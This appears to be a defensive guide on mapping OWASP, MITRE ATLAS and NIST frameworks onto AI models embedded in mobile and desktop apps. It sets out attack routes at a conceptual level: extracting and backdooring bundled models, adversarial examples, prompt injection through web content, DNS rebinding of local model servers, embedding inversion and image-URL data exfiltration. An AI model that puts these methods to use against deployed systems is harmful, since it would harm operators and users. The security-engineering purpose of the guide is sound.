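# Using OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and NIST frameworks to secure AI models inside mobile and desktop apps

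## What changes when an AI model ships inside an app, and what the frameworks are

An on-device AI model runs on the user's phone or computer instead of on a server. The app either includes the model when installed or downloads it later. Phones now contain chips for running these models, such as Apple's Neural Engine and Google's Tensor, and developers use these chips to fill in missing parts of a photograph, answer questions about a text or identify who is speaking in a recording. Language models now run on phones too. For example, Google's Gemma 4 family includes two variants for phones, E2B and E4B.

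Shipping an AI model inside an app puts it on hardware that belongs to someone else, possibly an attacker, rather than on a server behind the operator's own access controls. The operator is the organisation that builds and ships the app and answers for its security. Security teams can draw on extensive published guidance about attacks on AI, much of it from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community), MITRE (a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government) and NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency). To apply that guidance to an app, a team has to know what happens on the device and what kind of document each framework is.

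### One inference on a phone

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security of AI in mobile apps, divides an app with a built-in model into four layers: the code that handles input, the model file, the runtime and the hardware. Its example is an app that checks photographs of the skin for signs of cancer.

When the user photographs a mole, the app receives the picture through an operating system interface, such as CameraX on Android. The model accepts only a tensor, a block of numbers of a fixed shape, so the app's preprocessing code shrinks the picture and rescales its colour values. A common size for image models is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Typed text is converted similarly by a tokeniser, which cuts it into short pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

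The model file stores the model's structure (which operations to carry out, in which order), its weights, and the format of its input and output, often with extras such as a list of labels. The weights are the numbers that training adjusted until the model gave good answers. A small image classifier has a few million of them, and a language model for phones has a few billion. Google's LiteRT uses files ending in .tflite and Apple's Core ML uses .mlmodel, which makes a model easy to spot inside an app.

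Developers usually shrink the weights before shipping them. The commonest method is quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. In a typical scheme

r ≈ S × (q − Z),

where r is the original weight, q is the small whole number in the file, S is a scale and Z an offset. With S = 0.01 and Z = 0, a weight of 0.137 becomes 14, and the device reads it back as 0.14. Two billion weights take up 4 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 1 gigabyte at 4 bits, plus a little for the scales. The rounding costs some accuracy. It hides nothing, because the file has to carry S and Z for the model to work at all.

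The runtime is the software that loads the model file and computes its outputs. LiteRT and Core ML are runtimes, and so is llama.cpp, which many desktop apps use for language models. The runtime sets aside memory for the input, output and intermediate results, then runs each operation on the main processor, the graphics processor or the dedicated AI chip, depending on which supports it. For a language model, it repeats this process for every new piece of text. The hardware layer determines whether this happens in ordinary memory or in a protected part of the processor.

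The model's output is also a set of numbers, such as 0.83 for melanoma, which the app turns into a message and a referral to a dermatologist. If the app refers everyone who scores above 0.5, that threshold sits in ordinary program code, and someone who changed it to 0.95 would block this patient's referral without touching the model. Protecting only the model file is therefore not enough.

### The same request sent to a server

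The server version of the app looks much the same to the user, but the phone only takes the picture, sends it in a request and displays the reply. The model file, the runtime, the intermediate results and the hardware that runs the model all stay with the operator or its cloud provider.

Running the model on the phone keeps user data, such as a photograph of a mole, on the device, avoids a trip across the network, and lets the app work without a connection. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 papers from 2019 to 2025, adds that rules in fields such as health care and finance often restrict sending sensitive data to outside servers. It lists the drawbacks as limits on the size and type of model a device can run, poorer scalability and more maintenance.

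The two surveys seem to disagree about whether local inference improves security, but they can both be right because they are largely discussing different assets. Tsiatsikas and colleagues write that it reduces exposure to network attacks and narrows the attack surface to the device. Huang and colleagues write that it opens new attack surfaces because the model is on the device. A user's photograph is safer if it stays on the phone, but the operator's model is safer if it stays on the server. When an operator tells customers that an app is "more secure because it runs locally", the claim applies to their data, not to the model.

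### What white-box access gives an attacker

In security research, white-box access means having a model's structure and weights. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing the outputs, which is all a server normally offers.

The difference matters a good deal when an attacker builds an adversarial example, an input altered, often slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The attacker wants to know how a small change to each number in the input changes the model's error. This is the gradient ∇ₓL(f_w(x), y), where x is the input, f_w the model with weights w, y the correct answer and L a measure of the error. An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass, while one who can only query the model must estimate it by changing the numbers slightly and watching the output. The crudest method takes 150,528 extra queries for a single step on the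 skin photograph. Better methods need far fewer, but they all need a server that keeps responding to queries.

An attacker who has the model file may still lack convenient white-box access. Mobile formats contain what a runtime needs to compute outputs, but they often lack what is needed to compute gradients. The attacker then has to rebuild the missing part. Huang and colleagues list this "gradient reconstruction" as a separate type of attack. The operator may also have encrypted or scrambled the file.

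### What the device protects, and from whom

The operating system's sandbox gives each app its own storage and memory, which other apps cannot read, but it does little to stop the device's owner from reading an app's files. On Android, for instance, an app's package is an ordinary archive, which the user can copy off the phone with developer tools and unpack to get any model inside. Many desktop programs run outside any sandbox, and a program that the user starts can usually read the files of the user's other programs.

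In code signing, the developer attaches a cryptographic signature to the app, and the operating system rejects the package if anyone changes it after signing. An attacker on Android can bypass this check by altering the package and signing it again with their own key. The phone then treats it as a valid app from a different developer. The signature also doesn't cover a model that the app downloads after installation, so the app has to check that file itself.

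On a rooted or jailbroken device, the user or an attacker has removed the operating system's limits on access, so the sandbox no longer protects an app's data. Whoever controls the device can read any app's storage and memory, including an encrypted model once the app has decrypted it to run it.

Hardware designers built the trusted execution environment (TEE) to withstand even this. It is a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose memory the ordinary operating system cannot read. Some designs place the whole model inside the TEE, while others put only selected layers or weights there and leave the rest in ordinary memory, which is faster but exposes part of the computation. Tsiatsikas and colleagues accept that isolation makes attacks harder, but cite numerous studies that found ways past it.

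### How the operator's position changes

An operator can replace a faulty or stolen model on a server in an afternoon, and every user gets the new one. Once a model ships inside an app, old copies stay on the phones of users who don't update and on the disks of people who deliberately saved them. Huang and colleagues describe this as the model leaving the boundary that the developer controls. The developer then has to protect the model's confidentiality and integrity on the device after release, whether it is a stored file, a loaded copy or data in memory.

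The operator also loses the ability to detect and stop attacks as they happen. On a server, the operator can log queries, slow down a suspicious customer's requests and close accounts. An attacker with a copy of the model can try a million inputs overnight on a machine with no network connection. Every user has the same model file, so an adversarial example that works on the attacker's phone will probably work on everyone else's, although differences in cameras and chips can affect the result.

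An attacker can also alter the model. Huang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who extracts the model from a traffic-sign recognition system, plants a backdoor in it and reassembles the app. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input, here a pattern on a road sign. Someone who does this on their own phone mostly harms themselves, but it can harm others if the attacker gets them to install the altered app, or if the operator relies on the result. For example, if an app estimates age from a face on the phone and sends the server only the verdict "over 18", the user has a motive to alter the model, and the server has no photograph to check the result against.

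Some threats hardly change when a model moves from a server into an app. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the app's. It requires no access to the model file, so a web page containing such text can affect a local assistant much as it affects a hosted one.

The list makes the practical danger of the new threats look more certain than it is. Huang and colleagues found that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how the operator has deployed the model, and they judge the existing defences partial and costly. Roughly a third of the attack papers that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed concern adversarial attacks, but they found no paper that defends an on-device model against such attacks. About half the defences protect the model as intellectual property, although only a quarter of the attack papers cover that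 subject. Operators will therefore find more ready-made protection against theft than against manipulation.

### Six kinds of framework document

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating security frameworks as different views of a single programme. The advice is about general frameworks, but it applies equally well to the AI ones, because they are different kinds of document rather than rival versions of the same thing.

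**Lists of common weaknesses.** OWASP's "Top 10" lists each rank ten risks, with explanations and advice. OWASP (2026) announced the newest edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications on 2 September 2026. For the first time, contributors compared the experts' ranking with a large body of real incidents. This makes the list more reliable, though perhaps less so for on-device models, because an attack developed offline on the attacker's own phone leaves no log for anyone to report, so incident data probably undercount such attacks. OWASP also publishes lists for mobile apps, machine learning and AI agents, which are programs that let a model choose and carry out actions. A Top 10 is useful for making a team aware of risks, but it doesn't give testers pass-or-fail criteria.

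**Verification standards.** OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* contains 191 pass-or-fail requirements in twelve chapters. One example is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." OWASP divides the requirements into three levels and recommends at least the second for most production systems. OWASP says AISVS is not a governance framework, and it contains no method for assessing risk. An older OWASP standard, the Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS), sets security requirements for mobile apps in general. A mobile app with a model inside needs AISVS for the AI and MASVS for the rest of the app.

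**Knowledge bases of attacker behaviour.** MITRE's knowledge bases list techniques, which are numbered methods attackers use to reach a goal, and group them by goal. MITRE calls these goals tactics. The older of the two knowledge bases is ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as grounded in real-world observations. ATT&CK covers phones and ordinary computers in separate collections, so an operator with both a mobile and a desktop app has two to consult. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 78 techniques in the Mobile collection and 227 in the Enterprise collection, which includes Windows and macOS. The October 2026 release also added AI-focused techniques to Enterprise, so the criticism in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that ATT&CK wasn't written with AI systems in mind is now slightly out of date.

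ATLAS is the AI companion to ATT&CK, and MITRE (2023) modelled it on that framework. Its entries draw on attacks observed in the world and on realistic demonstrations by red teams (people who attack a system in order to test it), so an entry doesn't prove that criminals use the method. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a maturity filter that helps users tell mature threats from emerging ones. ATLAS is smaller than ATT&CK, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls it thin by comparison, but it is growing. Cunningham and Dotter count more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from one phase of work with industry.

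ATLAS also lists mitigations, MITRE's word for controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) points out that MITRE keeps these mitigations independent of any technology, so a team has to translate each one into something it can inspect in its own system. The team can look for that translation in the requirements of a verification standard.

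**Taxonomies of attacks.** NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks on machine learning by criteria such as the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and names each class. Engineers can use this shared vocabulary to check whether "model extraction" in one report means the same thing as "model theft" in another.

**Risk-management processes.** NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) covers how an organisation governs, maps, measures and manages AI risks, including security risks. RAND's *Appendix D. Key Sources and Recommended Reading* lists it as a framework for both security and trustworthiness. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from February 2024, covers cybersecurity as a whole and groups its outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues,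 2025), a preliminary draft, applies that framework to AI. Its three focus areas are securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The first is the most directly relevant to a model in an app.

SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST holds that it can be applied to AI in much the same way as to other software, provided that users select controls, adapt them and fill in the values the catalogue leaves open. An overlay is a ready-made set of controls prepared in this way. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* is a project to write overlays for five proposed use cases: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST divided the use cases by type of system and by role, so a skin classifier counts as predictive whether it runs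 on a phone or in a data centre. The operator therefore has to work out what is different about running it on a phone.

The table below lists the editions current in October 2026, with two exceptions. For ATLAS, it gives the latest release in AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an archive copy from June. For the AI RMF, it gives the date of the first version.

| Document | Publisher | Question it answers | Edition |
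|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | OWASP | Which risks matter most in apps built on language models? | 2026 |
| AISVS | OWASP | Does the AI system meet requirements that a tester can check? | 1.0 |
| ATT&CK | MITRE | How do attackers get into devices and networks, and what do they do there? | Version 20, 13 October 2026 |
| ATLAS | MITRE | How do attackers go after AI systems? | Monthly; 2026.05 in the copy from AICSR |
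| AI 100-2 | NIST | What class of attack is this? | 2025 (AI 100-2e2025) |
| AI RMF | NIST | How does an organisation decide about the risks of AI? | First version January 2023 |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Which cybersecurity outcomes should an organisation with AI put first? | Initial preliminary draft, 16 December 2025 |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | NIST | Which controls should the operator put in place? | In development |

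Some of these editions will soon be replaced. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, and NIST planned a fuller public draft of the Cyber AI Profile for 2026. A team that copies an identifier into its threat register (the table of an app's threats with their controls and tests) should record the edition too. OWASP recommends the form v1.0-C9.4.3 for AISVS because requirement numbers may change between versions.

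On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its overlay project from COSAiS to COSIS after an executive order required US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST left its earlier publications unchanged, so a search for current NIST guidance has to cover both terms.

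## Mapping the app: where the model runs, what is worth protecting and who attacks

A team can't tell which framework entries matter until it knows where each model runs, what an attacker would want from it and who could reach it. One app may use several models, so it is easier to map one feature at a time. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, take this approach to auditing AI built into an operating system. They start with a task, such as summarising a meeting from selected emails and a draft, then offering to send a follow-up message, and trace the data sources, stored results, tools, server fallbacks, logs and updates it depends on.

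For each feature, the team should:

1. Follow one request from the user's input to the final result, and note every model, file, data store and server involved.
2. Record how each model got onto the device, and who owns it, updates it and can read it.
3. List what an attacker could steal, alter or misuse.
4. Name the people and programs that could do so, including the device's owner.
5. Check whether each framework entry still works when the model is on the device.

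Chung and Badhe mark a path as absent only if there is evidence that it is absent, and otherwise as undetermined. The rule is useful here because an app's code doesn't always make it obvious that data leave the device. Google's *Gemini Nano*, a guide for Android developers, describes a programming interface that automatically sends requests to cloud models when the phone's own model is unavailable. According to Apple's *What's new in iOS 27*, the framework that gives apps access to Apple's on-device model now also works with cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, so a call to that framework doesn't prove that the model is local.

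### Five ways to deploy a model

The simplest pattern is to bundle the model in the app. The operator must then release a new version of the app to change the model, as Securing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* points out. Encryption is optional on Apple's platforms. Apple's *Encrypting a Model in Your App* tells developers to turn it on by adding a compiler flag and the location of a key file, so an operator who skips this step ships a readable model.

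An app can also download its model after installation. Apple's *Downloading and Compiling a Model on the User's Device* describes how the app fetches the model, compiles it on the device and moves the result to a permanent place, such as its own support folder. This saves space when users in different regions need different models. It also lets the operator replace a model without a new app release, although a phone that stays offline keeps the old one. The team should check who can download the file. If the server sends it to anyone who asks, an attacker can get the model without the app or even a phone.

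Apple and Google also supply models with their operating systems. On Android, a system service called AICore downloads and updates Gemini Nano, and all apps share one copy, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. The Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 run different versions of the model. Google's *About Android AICore* says that during an update, AICore keeps the old and new models for up to three days so that the phone can switch back if something goes wrong. Apple's model can also change with the operating system, and Apple told developers to retest their prompts because updating to iOS 26.4 or macOS 26.4 changes the model. The operator's users may therefore be running several different models, none of which the operator chose. Google nevertheless makes developers "solely responsible" for the safety of their part of the system.

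Chrome has a built-in model too, for now only on desktops and some Chromebooks. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) says that the browser downloads Gemini Nano when a website first calls a function that needs it. Chrome picks a larger or smaller variant depending on the computer's graphics processor. It checks for updates when it starts, and it can delete the model if the disk fills up, even while a website is using it. A website can't find out which version it is using, so its operator can't log it. The model sits in a folder under the user's own account. In *Checking storage use* (2025), a discussion among developers testing these features, one developer describes deleting the folder by hand, after which Chrome reported the model as missing.

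The last pattern is a local model server, a desktop program that loads a model and answers requests from other programs on the same computer. Ollama and the server included with llama.cpp are common examples. The operator may install the server along with its app, or the app may connect to one that the user already runs. In the second case, the user chooses the model, and the app can identify it only from what the server reports.

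| Pattern | Who owns the model | Who updates it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled in the app | The operator or its supplier | The operator, with a new app version | The device's owner; on many desktops, other programs too |
| Downloaded later | The operator or its supplier | The operator, when the app is online | The same people and programs, plus anyone to whom the download server sends it |
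| Supplied by the operating system | Apple, Google or another platform company | The platform company | Someone who roots the device or unpacks the system's firmware |
| Built into the browser | The browser's maker | The browser's maker | The computer's user and programs the user runs |
| Local model server | Whoever published the model | The user, or the operator if it installs the server | The computer's user and programs the user runs |

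The table applies to an unencrypted model. It leaves out the right to query the model, which more people often have than the right to read the file.

### What an attacker could want

The model's weights are the most obvious asset, but they aren't always secret. Anyone can get an unmodified copy of Gemma, so the operator loses nothing if someone copies it from an app. An attacker who alters the app's copy can still do harm. The team should therefore record separately whether each asset needs secrecy and whether it needs protection from changes. When an operator adds a small set of its own weights, often called an adapter, to a public model, the adapter is the part worth stealing.

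Keys include the one that decrypts the model and any credentials that let the app use other services. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* distinguishes between stealing an asset from storage and stealing it from a running program that holds it in decrypted form. Both belong on the map because a control that stops theft from storage often has no effect on theft from a running program.

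Prompts are easy to overlook. Many apps send the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every request. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests keeping prompts in text files or in the catalogues that hold an app's other text. This makes them easier to maintain, but a user who unpacks the app can read them too. Google advises developers who combine local and cloud models to keep sensitive system prompts on the server. A purely local app needs the prompt on the device, so the prompt shouldn't contain anything the operator has to keep secret. If filters that block certain inputs or outputs run on the device, an attacker can study and remove them.

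The user's data may include much more than the original files. A retrieval store holds documents in a searchable form so that the app can find relevant passages and add them to the prompt. It often represents each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024), a study for Google, lists these stores among the data on a device that need protection. Chung and Badhe argue that embeddings, summaries and inferred facts are private information in their own right. For example, an email's summary and embedding may remain after the user deletes the email. Google says that AICore keeps no record of inputs and outputs, but an app that saves its own chat history still has to protect it.

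Tool permissions determine how much damage a misled model can do. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that reads a calendar or sends a message. For each tool, the team should note what it can read, change and send, and whose credentials it uses. The team should also note which of the app's actions other assistants can call. For instance, Apple's App Intents framework lets Siri act on an app's content.

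The final asset is the decision that the output drives. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) is a useful case.

*Breaking SafetyCore* describes an attack on SafetyCore, an Android app whose model predicts whether an image contains sensitive content. The paper explains that the app relies on accurate predictions, so an attacker who can change them has defeated the app without stealing anything. For each output of its own model, the team should write down who acts on it, what happens if it is wrong and whether anyone else checks it.

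### How desktops differ from phones

Many desktop programs run outside a sandbox, so malware that a user runs by mistake can often copy an app's model, chat history and retrieval store without special rights. An ordinary Windows program can usually also read the memory of another program that the same user started with the same rights, but macOS blocks this for programs built with Apple's hardened runtime.

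Administrator rights are also more common on desktops. The owner of a home computer usually has them from the start, while the owner of a phone has to root or jailbreak it to get similar powers. On a company laptop, the administrator may be the employer rather than the user. Chung and Badhe therefore treat people who share a device, administrators and repairers, and malware without root access as separate classes of attacker. They warn that a test against one class doesn't cover a stronger one, and that the right to manage a device doesn't alone give access to readable data. The team should therefore record the actual route to the data, such as a backup or a repair tool.

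A local model server gives attackers another way to reach the model. A server that listens on the address 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same computer, but any program on that computer can connect, usually from any user account. Unless the server requires a key, a program that can't read the model file can still query the model. If someone sets the server to accept connections from other devices, anyone on the same network may be able to use it.

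Websites can sometimes reach a local server as well, because the browser runs on the same computer. Browsers normally stop a website from reading the server's reply, but DNS rebinding can bypass this protection. The attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's server and then to 127.0.0.1, so the browser treats the local server as part of the attacker's website. The local server can prevent this by rejecting requests addressed to an unfamiliar domain name. The team can run the app and list its open ports with a tool such as netstat or lsof. It should do the same on Android, where apps can also open local ports.

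### Three kinds of attacker, and the owner as attacker

Huang and colleagues' four layers (input handling, the model file, the runtime and the hardware) show where an attack can take place. Huang and colleagues also divide attackers into three classes by what they can control:

- An input-level attacker controls the data that the model receives but leaves the model and the device unchanged.
- A model-level attacker reads or alters the model file and doesn't need to control the input.
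- An execution-level attacker watches or interferes with the model as it runs, at the runtime or hardware layer. This may mean copying a decrypted model from memory or working out its structure from the device's power use.

In the app that estimates a user's age from their face, an input-level attacker might hold up a photograph of an older person, a model-level attacker might change the weights, and an execution-level attacker might intercept the result as the runtime returns it. An attacker could also change the age limit in the app's ordinary code. The team should add this attack to its map, even though it doesn't fit neatly into any of the classes because Huang and colleagues exclude general app vulnerabilities unless they interact directly with the model.

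Huang and colleagues consider input-level attacks less practical than model-level ones, since users normally control what goes into their own apps. This is reasonable for a skin-cancer app, where a stranger would struggle to alter the photograph. It is less convincing for an assistant that reads emails and web pages, which other people write. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem when they list malicious prompts and poisoned app data among the risks of AI agents. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), a study of Apple's own models, likewise treats a remote sender of content as the weakest attacker but the most important one for features such as spam filtering.

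An attacker who owns the device is the hardest to defend against. NCC Group counts ordinary users as attackers because they may want to disable a language model's filters. The owner can play all three of Huang and colleagues' roles, take as long as they like and remove any check that runs only in the app. Special hardware can make this harder, but the operator can't assume that the device is trustworthy.

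How much this matters depends on whom the attack harms. A device owner who copies a valuable model harms the operator, and one such person can put the model online for everyone. Fraud against an age check grows with the number of people who use the altered app, so the operator may be able to limit it by checking the result another way.

The owner can also be the victim, because a partner who knows the phone's passcode, a repair shop or malware may want the owner's data rather than the operator's model. A control that locks the owner out does not protect the owner if the attacker can open the app and read the chat history. The map therefore needs to show whose interests each control protects.

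### Three questions for each framework entry

Much of the guidance on AI security grew out of models that run on servers. A team can use three questions, which aren't part of the frameworks themselves, to find out whether an entry carries over to its app:

1. Does the entry assume that the operator holds the only copy of the model?
2. Does it assume that the operator sees the queries?
3. Does it assume that the operator can change or withdraw the model at once?

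If the answer to all three questions is no, the entry carries over. A warning about prompt injection, for example, does. If any answer is yes, the team has to check whether the assumption is true for its own deployment pattern. If the assumption is false, the entry either needs changing or doesn't work.

A false assumption often makes a threat easier to carry out and usually makes a control weaker. An attacker who can copy the model file doesn't need to reconstruct the model from thousands of answers, and a limit on queries has no effect on someone who runs their own copy. A plan to withdraw a faulty model can still work in a changed form, for example if the app refuses to run a model past its expiry date. Microsoft similarly recommends releasing keys and other sensitive assets on a renewable lease. It also warns that disconnected devices can't rely on live detection, policy updates or revocation.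 Even a lease won't remove a copy that the device's owner has already saved in readable form.

The answers are less clear-cut for models supplied by the operating system. AICore limits how many requests each app can make and accepts them only from the app on the screen. This slows an attacker down, but the operator doesn't set the limit, and the attacker can use several phones. The operator can't replace the model either, although it can design its app so that a server can switch off the affected feature.

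### What a limit on attempts is worth

The value of seeing and limiting queries is easiest to show with some arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt at an attack has a probability p of success and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another. The probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1% and a server blocks the attacker after 10 attempts, the attacker has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰ chance of success, or about 10%. With a copy of the model and 300 offline attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At one attempt per second, this takes five minutes. A defence that cuts p to 0.1% raises the time needed for a 95% chance to about 50 minutes. Such a defence helps a lot when a server strictly limits attempts, but is only a minor inconvenience to an attacker with their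 own copy.

These figures are only a guide, because real attempts are rarely independent. Many models always give the same output for the same input and settings, so repeating a failed attempt achieves nothing. Different attempts may also fail for the same reason. Suppose that half of all targets resist every attempt and the other half give way 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts succeed against only about half of the targets, not 95%.

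An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula predicts. Someone with the weights can use gradients to improve each attempt, and may need far fewer than 300. The server's limit may also be weaker than it looks, because an attacker with 30 accounts gets 300 attempts unless the operator notices that one attacker controls them all.

An attack that works offline may still fail on someone else's device. If 80% of the attacks that work on the attacker's copy also work on the victim's, the 95% chance falls to 76%. The drop is likely to be smaller when both devices have the same bundled model, and larger when the operating system or browser has supplied different versions.

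## Checking the app against the OWASP lists and standards

An app with a model inside needs both OWASP's mobile lists and its AI lists. The mobile documents assume that attackers have the app, can unpack it and can run it on a phone they control, but they contain little about models. The AI documents describe attacks on models in detail, but many of their controls rely on a server between the attacker and the weights. Many of the AI controls, but few of the mobile entries, therefore don't apply when the operator doesn't hold the only copy of the model, can't see the queries or can't withdraw the model at once.

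### Which documents to open, and in what order

It makes sense to start with the app, because attackers usually reach a bundled model by unpacking the package. OWASP's Mobile Top 10 ranks risks to phone apps, and MASVS sets requirements that address similar concerns. The next list to check depends on the type of model. The Machine Learning Security Top 10 covers classifiers, such as the skin-cancer model, and the Top 10 for LLM Applications covers language models. If the language model can call tools, the team should add the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. For both types of model, the team can then look up controls in the AI Exchange, a large OWASP reference that also covers threats, and test against the requirements in AISVS.

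The OWASP AI Exchange recommends starting instead with its own risk analysis and using the LLM list only for a quick overview. That suits a team with time to read more than 200 pages. A small app team will probably find its first real problems sooner by starting with the short lists, though it shouldn't stop there.

| Document | Use it for | Edition | Text on models that run on a device |
|---|---|---|---|
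| Mobile Top 10 | Every mobile app | 2024 | Counts pre-trained models among the things that make an app worth taking apart |
| MASVS | Every mobile app | 2.1 (2024) | No control specific to models |
| Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Classifiers and other predictive models | Draft 0.3 (2023) | No separate entry |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications | Language models | 2026 | The 2025 supply-chain entry covered on-device models |
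| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Language models that call tools | December 2025 | No separate entry |
| AI Exchange | Choosing controls | Continuously updated | Covers theft and alteration of any deployed model |
| AISVS | Testing controls | 1.0 | A draft had items for mobile and edge devices |

Neither mobile document has a known 2026 edition, but the LLM list does, and OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) dates it to 3 August. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that this edition kept all ten categories from 2025 but reordered eight. Older commentary is still useful once the team has matched the old category numbers to the new ones. For example, NowSecure's *The OWASP AI LLM Top 10* (2025) goes through the previous edition from a mobile app perspective.

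The numbers in OWASP's LLM list are easy to get wrong because they change between editions. RAND links its controls for protecting weights to "LLM10: Model Theft", which is from an early edition. LLM10 was Unbounded Consumption in 2025 and is Improper Output Handling in 2026. A threat register that lists only "LLM10" could refer to any of these three risks.

### Entries from the mobile list

Insufficient binary protection (M7) is about attackers who take an app apart to read its secrets or change how it works. It also applies to model files, but the usual defence, obfuscation, doesn't protect them. Obfuscation rewrites compiled code to make it hard to follow, while the model sits in the package as a separate file with a recognisable extension and stays readable. The operator needs to protect that file separately. For a public model such as Gemma, only the part of M7 about tampering matters.

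Inadequate supply chain security (M2) also applies to models, but in a different form, because operators often get models from someone else. Ordinary scanners compare the versions of an app's libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities, so they can find an outdated copy of llama.cpp but can't detect a backdoor in a model's weights. The model's publisher may provide a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, but the hash no longer matches after the operator quantises the weights. The operator therefore has to check the original file before converting it, then make a new hash of the file it ships.

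The LLM list has its own supply-chain entry, ranked fourth in 2026. F5's *AI Security*, a commentary on the 2025 edition, warns that the spread of on-device language models has widened the attack surface of the whole supply chain. The 2025 entry includes a scenario in which an attacker unpacks a mobile app, swaps in a tampered model and persuades people to install the altered app. For models on edge devices, the entry recommends encryption, integrity checks and the device maker's attestation service, which supplies signed evidence of what software the device is running. This is among the most directly usable advice in the lists. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* says the 2026 edition includes "artifact-trust failure", a term that fits an app that loads whatever model file it finds in its folder.

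Insecure data storage (M9) applies unchanged to AI apps, but the team has to check more kinds of data. Chat histories and saved prompts are easy to recognise as sensitive. Embeddings are sensitive too, but teams often treat them as harmless because they look like meaningless numbers. OWASP AI Exchange's *Runtime conventional security threats* explains that attackers can reconstruct text from stored embeddings. Reported results range from recovering 50–70% of the words in a sentence to recovering 92% of short inputs exactly. Newer methods don't require the attacker to train a model for the particular system that produced the embeddings. Adding noise makes recovery harder, but it also makes search worse and doesn't fully prevent the attack.

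The retrieval store therefore needs the same protection as the documents it was built from. If a phone's automatic backup copies the store to the cloud, the backup needs that protection too. The Exchange points out that a company may rate a leak as minor because "only the embeddings leaked", and then misjudge whether the GDPR requires it to report the breach to the data protection authority.

The input part of insufficient input and output validation (M4) still applies to an app with an AI model, but it doesn't cover every harmful input. The app should reject malformed pictures, which may crash the code that decodes them. But an adversarial example is a valid picture of the right size, so it passes ordinary validation. A team can therefore tick off M4 for its skin classifier without having done anything about this attack.

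M4 also applies to the model's output, which the LLM list covers under Improper Output Handling. A model's reply is untrusted text, even though it comes from inside the app. If the app displays the reply as a web page, any code in the reply may run there. The OWASP AI Exchange describes a less noticeable attack, in which an attacker gets the model to put private data into the address of an image. When the app loads the image, it sends the data to the attacker's server. Running the model locally without network access doesn't prevent this, because the part of the app that displays the reply makes the request.

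The other six mobile entries take less work:

| Entry | Where the model comes in | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| M1 Improper credential usage | Keys for a cloud fallback, shipped in the package | Carries over |
| M3 Insecure authentication and authorisation | A server accepts the verdict "over 18" from the app | Carries over changed: a login identifies the user but doesn't prove that the model ran unaltered |
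| M5 Insecure communication | Model downloads | Carries over, but encryption in transit doesn't hide the file from the device's owner |
| M6 Inadequate privacy controls | Summaries and inferred facts that outlast the original data | Carries over, with more data to list |
| M8 Security misconfiguration | An open port or shared component through which other apps can query the model | Carries over |
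| M10 Insufficient cryptography | An encrypted model with its key in the same package | Carries over changed: even good encryption protects only the stored copy |

MASVS has eight groups of controls: storage, cryptography, authentication, network, platform, code, resilience and privacy. The resilience group matters most for a valuable model. It covers checking the platform's integrity, resisting tampering, and hindering analysis of the app both at rest and while it runs. OWASP treats these controls as extra layers, so an app without them isn't automatically vulnerable. The code group includes a way to force users to update, which an operator can use to retire a faulty bundled model. If the app won't start until it's updated, most people can't keep using the old model, though someone who has already copied the file still can.

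### Entries for classifiers

The Machine Learning Security Top 10 is old and still a draft, but no other OWASP top ten is about predictive models. Three of its entries, data poisoning (ML02), transfer-learning attacks (ML07) and model skewing (ML08), mostly happen during training or retraining. They apply unchanged if the operator trains the model; otherwise, they are questions for the supplier. Many small teams build their classifiers through transfer learning, which adapts an existing model to a new task, so ML07 deserves more attention than its position on the list suggests.

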